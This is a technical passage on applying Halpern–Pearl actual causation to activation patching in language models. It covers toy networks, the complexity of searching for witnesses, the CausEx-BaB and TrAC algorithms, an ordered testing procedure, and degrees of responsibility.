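y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs, so the two cancel. Let φ be the event y > 0. The values of h₁ to h₄ are (1, 1, 1, 1) in the clean run, where y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) in the corrupted run, where y = −1. Noising h₂ alone gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. By the but-for test, h₂ = 1 is a cause of φ under all three Halpern–Pearl definitions, and it also passes Lee and Bareinboim's conditions. But if we noise h₁ and h₂ together, they cancel again and y stays at 1. The network tells the two prompts apart by h₃ and h₄. The verdict on h₂ correctly describes what happens when h₂ changes alone, but it is a poor guide to how the network normally works. The paper considers exact cancellation of this kind unlikely in practice.

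#### Reducing the divergence

The proposed correction applies to methods such as DAS that learn which part of an activation to swap. It adds a term to the training loss, called the counterfactual latent loss, that penalizes patched activations for being far from the average of natural activations that carry the values the patch is meant to produce. With a small weight on this term, Boundless DAS kept its accuracy in the language model, and its patched activations diverged less from natural ones.

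The paper then tested a modified version on synthetic data with ten classes. Training on the model's behaviour alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the relevant dimensions, while training on the new loss alone gave 0.007. Accuracy was above 99% in both cases. The new loss also transferred better to classes outside the training set. Across 30 training runs, greater divergence predicted lower accuracy on such classes, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy.

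The method reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and it cannot rule out remaining hidden pathways. Plain patching has nothing to train, so the paper's other suggestions are more useful for it. One is to check whether a patch activates neurons that are inactive on natural inputs. Another is to isolate the part of a patched activation that differs from its nearest natural neighbours, add it to other natural activations, and see whether the output changes.

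### Is a normal witness one that is in distribution?

For a network, one might replace Halpern and Hitchcock's "normal" with "in distribution" and accept only witnesses that resemble natural runs. This standard would exclude every informative patch if it applied to the whole network, because a patch that changes a component's value makes that value differ from what the component's equation gives for its inputs, which never happens in an unpatched run. The standard therefore has to apply to only part of the network, such as the values that the final step receives. The table shows the standard applied to the toy networks.

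| Patched run | Values the final step receives | Can an unpatched run supply them? | Conclusion drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-throwing: ST noised, BH frozen | SH = 0, BH = 0 | yes, the corrupted run does | ST is a cause (accepted) |
| Switch without a gate: S changed, C₂ frozen | C₁ = 0, C₂ = 0 | no | S is a cause (disputed) |
| Switch with a gate: S noised, C₂ frozen | C₁ = 0, C₂ = 0 | yes, the corrupted run does | S is a cause (disputed) |
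| Loaded gun: A denoised | A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 | yes, if a third prompt gives these values | A is a cause (wrong) |
| Cancelling pair: h₂ noised | 1, 3, 1, 1 | no | h₂ is a cause (misleading) |

The standard accepts Suzy's throw and rejects the plain switch, whereas the modified definition alone cannot do both. But adding a gate to the switch makes its witness acceptable again, because a closed gate also leaves both heads off. The loaded gun can pass too, because there may be an ordinary prompt on which A and B are active and C is not. The denoised run would then correctly show what the network does on that prompt, but it would still be wrong to conclude that A produced the behaviour in the clean run, where B was off. The sufficiency checks are therefore still needed when the patched activations are natural.

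Divergence measures how far an activation lies from a reference set of natural ones, so it can always rank two activations. Normality instead compares a whole witness world with the actual world, and some pairs of worlds may have no ranking. Halpern suggests that the world with poison and no antidote arguably can't be ranked against the actual one, which is enough to exclude it as a witness. Activation statistics also contain no norms of duty or negligence, which Lee and Bareinboim say a normality ranking can reflect, as when we blame a gardener for a plant that died of thirst.

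Finally, normality is judged against the actual run, so it is more permissive on unusual prompts than a fixed limit on divergence, which is the same for every prompt. If the clean prompt is unusual, ordinary values from a corrupted prompt will tend to count as more normal than the actual ones, and the ranking will exclude very little. Schumacher's example of the blocked tracks shows what can go wrong in such cases.

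## Searching for a witness in a real network

A null result rules out only one frozen set, and an experimenter has to rule out every frozen set to show that a component is not a cause under the modified definition. If each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small is one variable, then testing one candidate head with one alternative value leaves 143 other heads that the experimenter can either freeze or recompute. This gives 2¹⁴³ frozen sets, or about 10⁴³.

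Many of these sets produce the same run, because freezing a head matters only if it is in a later layer than the candidate. The table gives the number of distinct runs and how long they would take at a thousand runs per second.

| Layer of the candidate | Heads in later layers | Distinct runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (the last) | 0 | 1 | instant |
| 10 | 12 | 4,096 | 4 seconds |
| 9 | 24 | 17 million | 5 hours |
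| 8 | 36 | 69 billion | 2 years |
| 7 | 48 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 9,000 years |
| 0 (the first) | 132 | 5 × 10³⁹ | 10²⁹ years |

An exhaustive search is therefore feasible for the name mover heads in layers 9 and 10, but not for the heads in layer 7 that influence their queries.

The original and updated definitions allow more witnesses. Each of the other heads can respond freely, stay at its clean value or stay at its corrupted value, which gives 3¹⁴³ witnesses, or about 10⁶⁸, even without intermediate values. A witness that satisfies AC2(a) must then pass the sufficiency checks, and the updated definition requires 2¹⁴³ of them for each witness, though again many coincide.

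### How hard the problem is in theory

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. The table gives the classes for deciding whether something is a cause. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in its class.

| Definition | A single event | A group of events |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Σ₂ᴾ-complete, or NP-complete if every variable has only two values | never a cause |
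| Updated | Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even if every variable has only two values | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified | NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

Eiter and Lukasiewicz proved the results for the original definition, *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* those for the updated one, and Halpern those for the modified one. (The appendix by Strobel and colleagues gives D₂ᴾ for the modified definition, but this is the result for the updated one.)

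If a problem is in NP, a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes" answer. Under the modified definition, the evidence is a witness, and checking it takes one patched run. Σ₂ᴾ is harder because checking the evidence can itself require a long search. Under the older definitions, finding a witness isn't enough, because φ must also be shown to survive every sufficiency check. The D classes combine two tasks. For a group of events, these are finding a witness for the whole group and showing that no smaller part has one.

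Halpern's proof for the modified definition shows why choosing a frozen set is hard. It starts from satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula ψ true. Suppose ψ contains the variables X₁ to Xₙ. We build a network in which each of these variables copies a component X₀, and the output is Y = X₀ ∧ ψ. In the actual run everything is 0.

If we change X₀ to 1, every copy becomes 1 except those we have frozen at 0. Choosing which copies to freeze is the same as choosing which variables in ψ are false, so X₀ = 0 is a cause of Y = 0 exactly when some choice makes ψ true. For example, let ψ be true when exactly one of X₁ and X₂ is 1. Changing X₀ with nothing frozen makes both 1, so Y stays at 0, but if we also freeze X₁, Y becomes 1. A fast method for finding frozen sets in any network would therefore quickly solve every satisfiability problem,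 and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

These results concern the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier to search if only a few heads respond to a patch. The finding that the problem is easier for two-valued variables does not help with patching, because even if an experimenter copies only clean and corrupted values, the recomputed components take values from neither run.

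### Two exact algorithms from 2026

Two recent algorithms find every cause under the modified definition in small causal models. Neither searches the internal components of a language model.

#### CausEx-BaB

Strobel and colleagues' algorithm, CausEx-BaB, takes a trained network and a causal model of its binary input features. For a given candidate, it starts without deciding whether to freeze or recompute each of the other features. It calculates an interval covering all the values each feature could take, then passes these intervals through the network to get bounds on the output, which determine its next step.

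- If the outcome occurs everywhere within them, none of the frozen sets can reveal a dependence, and the algorithm discards them all at once.
- If the outcome occurs nowhere within them, every one of the frozen sets is a witness.
- Otherwise, the algorithm picks an undecided feature, considers the frozen and recomputed cases separately, and repeats the calculation for each.

It tests small candidates first and skips any that contain a cause it has already found, which ensures minimality.

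The loan applicant mentioned earlier has high expenses, negative cashflow and a risk score of 0.66, which is above the 0.5 threshold for "high risk". Changing the expenses alone lowers the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a but-for cause of the "high risk" outcome. Changing the cashflow alone leaves the applicant at high risk, because the causal model then gives them unsecured exposure, which they did not actually have. This exposure compensates for the change in cashflow, as a backup head would. Changing the cashflow while freezing unsecured exposure at its actual value brings the score below 0.5, so negative cashflow is also a cause.

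The applicant's high income is not a cause. The first bounds on the score, 0.08 and 1.00, were inconclusive, but after two rounds of splitting, the applicant was still at high risk in all four remaining cases.

Strobel and colleagues tested the algorithm on randomly generated causal models, with a limit of 180 seconds per run. It completed every run with up to 28 features. At 28, the worst case involves 2.3 × 10¹³ pairs of a candidate and a frozen set, and the median time was 34.5 seconds. A third of the runs timed out at 30 features, and all did at 34. Trying every pair directly already failed at 22 features.

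The number of features was the main obstacle. With 10 features, enlarging the network from 96 to 8,160 hidden units barely changed the running time. Limiting the search to causes of at most eight features let the algorithm complete almost all runs with up to 38 features, but such a limit would miss about 40% of the causes the full search found.

To use this method in a language model, we would have to treat heads or neurons as variables. The algorithm relies on each variable having only one alternative value, but an activation has infinitely many. Strobel and colleagues consider continuous variables a separate problem, because someone would first have to specify which interventions to allow and what counts as a minimal cause.

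#### TrAC

TrAC, an algorithm by Woydt and colleagues, searches in the opposite direction. It starts from the ways the outcome could fail and traces them back through the equations. For each set of variables that one might overwrite, it records every combination of values for which the outcome fails. To test a candidate with a given frozen set, it looks for a recorded combination in which the frozen variables have their actual values. This one lookup covers every alternative value of the candidate.

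In the rock-throwing network, the bottle survives only if neither rock hits it, so SH and BH must both be 0. Tracing back from there gives four pairs that prevent the shattering when both members are 0: SH with BH, SH with BT, ST with BH, and ST with BT. Of these variables, only BH was 0 in the actual run, so it is the only one we may freeze at 0. BH is paired with SH and ST, so those are the two causes.

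TrAC needs up to 3ᵃ lookups, where a is the number of variables upstream of the outcome. Woydt and colleagues ran it on 390 random models with 3 to 15 variables, but at 16 variables it ran out of memory on a machine with 32 GB. Each additional true-or-false variable doubles the number of combinations to store, so 144 heads with only two values each would require about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations. The method also does not extend to the original definition, whose sufficiency clause has to hold for every subset, because a single lookup cannot check that.

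### An ordered test for a short list

For a language model, it is more practical to test a short list of components, such as the heads identified in an earlier patching study. The procedure below is assembled from the definitions and is not a published protocol. It starts with the runs that take the least compute and are the most conclusive.

As an example, let X be the candidate and A, B and M the other components on the list. We assume each component can only be 0 or 1. The prompt sets X, A and B to 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. M is 1 only if X and A are both 1, and it opposes the behaviour. The logit difference is L = 3X + 3A + B − M − 1.5, and φ is the event L > 0.

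| Step | New runs | L | Definitions served | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baselines: run both prompts without patches | 2 | 4.5 and −1.5 | all three | the prompt pair is usable |
| 2. Plain noising: noise X | 1 | 2.5 | all three | φ holds |
| 3. Clean-frozen subsets: noise X with M frozen at its clean value | 1 | 1.5 | all three | X = 1 alone is not a cause under the modified definition |
| 4. Denoising: denoise X | 1 | 1.5 | original and updated | φ returns |
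| 5. Restoration: denoise X and restore M to its clean value | 1 | 0.5 | original and updated | X = 1 is a cause under the original definition |
| 6. Partial corruption: keep X clean and corrupt only A or only B | 3 | 2.5, 1.5 and 3.5 | updated | X = 1 is a cause under the updated definition |
| 7. Minimality: noise X and A together | 1 | −0.5 | modified | X = 1 is part of a cause, with A = 1 |

If φ had been false at step 2 or 3, the test could have stopped there, since X = 1 would have been a cause under all three definitions. One run at step 3 covers seven non-empty frozen sets because A and B are not downstream of X, so freezing them changes nothing.

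Steps 4 to 6 test the witness that corrupts both A and B. A failure at any of these steps would have ruled out only this witness, and the experimenter could then have tried corrupting A or B alone. If M did not oppose the behaviour, the ordering condition would hold, and the successful denoising run would make steps 5 and 6 unnecessary.

Step 6 has four checks, since we can corrupt only A or only B, and either restore M or recompute it. Corrupting only B leaves M at its clean value, so the two checks that do this are the same run. The two checks that corrupt only A give L = 2.5 with M recomputed and L = 1.5 with M restored.

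The pair in step 7 is a cause under the modified definition only if neither X = 1 nor A = 1 passes alone. Steps 2 and 3 showed that X = 1 does not. The two runs in step 6 that corrupt only A showed the same for A = 1, because they are the same as noising A with M recomputed or frozen. Trying B as the partner first would have required two more runs, which give L = 1.5 with M recomputed and 0.5 with M frozen.

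The test took ten runs. For a longer list, with d components downstream of X and b others, steps 3 and 5 each take up to 2ᵈ − 1 runs, and step 6, which only the updated definition requires, takes up to 2ᵈ(2ᵇ − 2). With five components of each kind, the limits are 31, 31 and 960 runs. With ten of each, the limit for step 6 alone is more than a million.

Backup heads can make even step 3 take a lot of compute. The 34 that Gupta and colleagues counted in the largest Pythia model have about 17 billion subsets. It makes sense to freeze all the known backups together in the first run, because if φ fails in that run, there is no need to test other subsets.

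In a real network, the prompt affects the components through the embeddings, so the list must also include the embeddings that differ between the prompts, as another background component. The network recomputes unlisted components in every run, so they are part of the equations that connect the listed ones. The verdict therefore applies only to this smaller causal model, and adding a head to the list can change the verdict.

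### A proposed tool without a sufficiency clause

*A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)*, a page in Mechanistic Validity's documentation for interpretability tools, describes a program that would find the actual causes of a language model's output on each prompt. In May 2026, the page listed the program as not yet implemented.

The page gives a good reason to build such a program. An average patching score of 0.5 over 100 prompts could mean that a head contributes moderately to all of them, or that it is decisive for half and irrelevant to the rest. The program would report how often each component is an actual cause. A component that is a cause on more than 80% of prompts would count as always operative.

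The page's version of AC2, however, is too weak. It requires only that the output changes when we set X to some x′ and some other variables W to some values w′. The values w′ need not be the actual ones, and there is no sufficiency clause. A component that has no effect can then pass, like the sneeze in the forest fire, if setting W to w′ changes the output by itself. Nearly every component would then be a cause on nearly every prompt, and the program would classify them all as always operative.

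The page also explains AC2 as requiring that intervening on the component changes the output under some contingency. On a stricter reading, this means comparing two runs that have the same W and differ only in X. Irrelevant components would fail this test, but Billy's throw would still pass, because the shattering depends on it once we hold Suzy's throw at 0. Halpern points out that Billy's throw would count as a cause if the definition had only AC1, AC2(a) and AC3.

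The page's suggested search method could make this mistake. It ablates everything except the candidate, then restores components one at a time until the output depends on the candidate. Suppose the candidate is Billy's throw, BT, and the search begins with ST, SH and BH at 0. If it first lets BH recompute, the bottle shatters if and only if Billy throws, so the search stops and returns BT as a cause. A restoration check that sets BH to its clean value of 0 would catch the error. A simpler correction is to allow only clean values in W, which turns the page's AC2 into that of the modified definition and requires no sufficiency checks.

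### Degree of responsibility

An experimenter can report how much the background has to change before the outcome depends on a component, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define an event's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of background variables that a witness changes from their actual values. An event that is not a cause has degree 0. They use the original Halpern–Pearl definition of causation.

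If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters have to switch sides before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has degree of responsibility 1/6 for the win. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the winner's voters has degree 1.

The same calculation applies to eleven heads that each add 1 to L in the clean run and 0 when corrupted, if φ requires at least six of them to add 1. Under the modified definition, any six heads form a cause, which gives 462 overlapping causes, so it is easier to report that each head has degree of responsibility 1/6. In the ten-run example, X has degree 1/2, because its value becomes decisive once we corrupt A. The denoising witness also corrupts B and would give 1/3, but the definition uses the witness with the fewest changes.

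The degree depends on how we choose the variables. Corrupting the embedding of the one word that differs between the milk prompts counts as one change, even though many heads then take their corrupted values. Corrupting those heads directly would count as one change per head.

Freezing a component at its clean value does not count as a change, so any component that breaks φ in step 2 or 3 has degree 1, however many backups we froze. By this rule, Suzy's throw should have degree 1, because the shattering depends on it once we freeze BH at its actual value of 0. Chockler and Halpern instead assign it 1/2, which is correct if we exclude the frozen run, where Billy throws, Suzy does not, and the bottle survives. They suggest elsewhere in the paper that one might exclude it as unreasonable, since Billy's throw is supposed to be accurate. The best remaining witness then requires one change, stopping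 Billy from throwing, which gives a degree of 1/2.

Strobel and colleagues instead define the degree as 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of variables in the smallest frozen set that works under the modified definition. This gives Suzy's throw degree 1/2 without excluding anything. For the loan applicant, high expenses have degree 1 and negative cashflow has degree 1/2. In patching, this version measures how many backups hide a head's effect. A head that breaks φ only when we freeze 34 backups would have degree 1/35, even if it adds a great deal to L. Researchers should therefore report the change in L alongside the degree.

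Finding the degree of responsibility is not much harder than deciding whether something is a cause. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* shows that for models with two-valued variables, the number of NP questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. Each question tests whether a given number of changes is enough, and the answer halves the remaining range. With 143 other heads, eight answers would be enough to find Chockler and Halpern's k, though each question can be as hard as the original search.

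Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, the expected degree of responsibility given an agent's uncertainty. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which, each has degree of blame 1/10. Averaging a head's responsibility over a set of prompts is the same kind of calculation. The average has the weakness that Mechanistic Validity identifies in patching scores, since a head with an average of 1/2 may have degree 1/2 on every prompt, or degree 1 on half of them and degree 0 on the rest.
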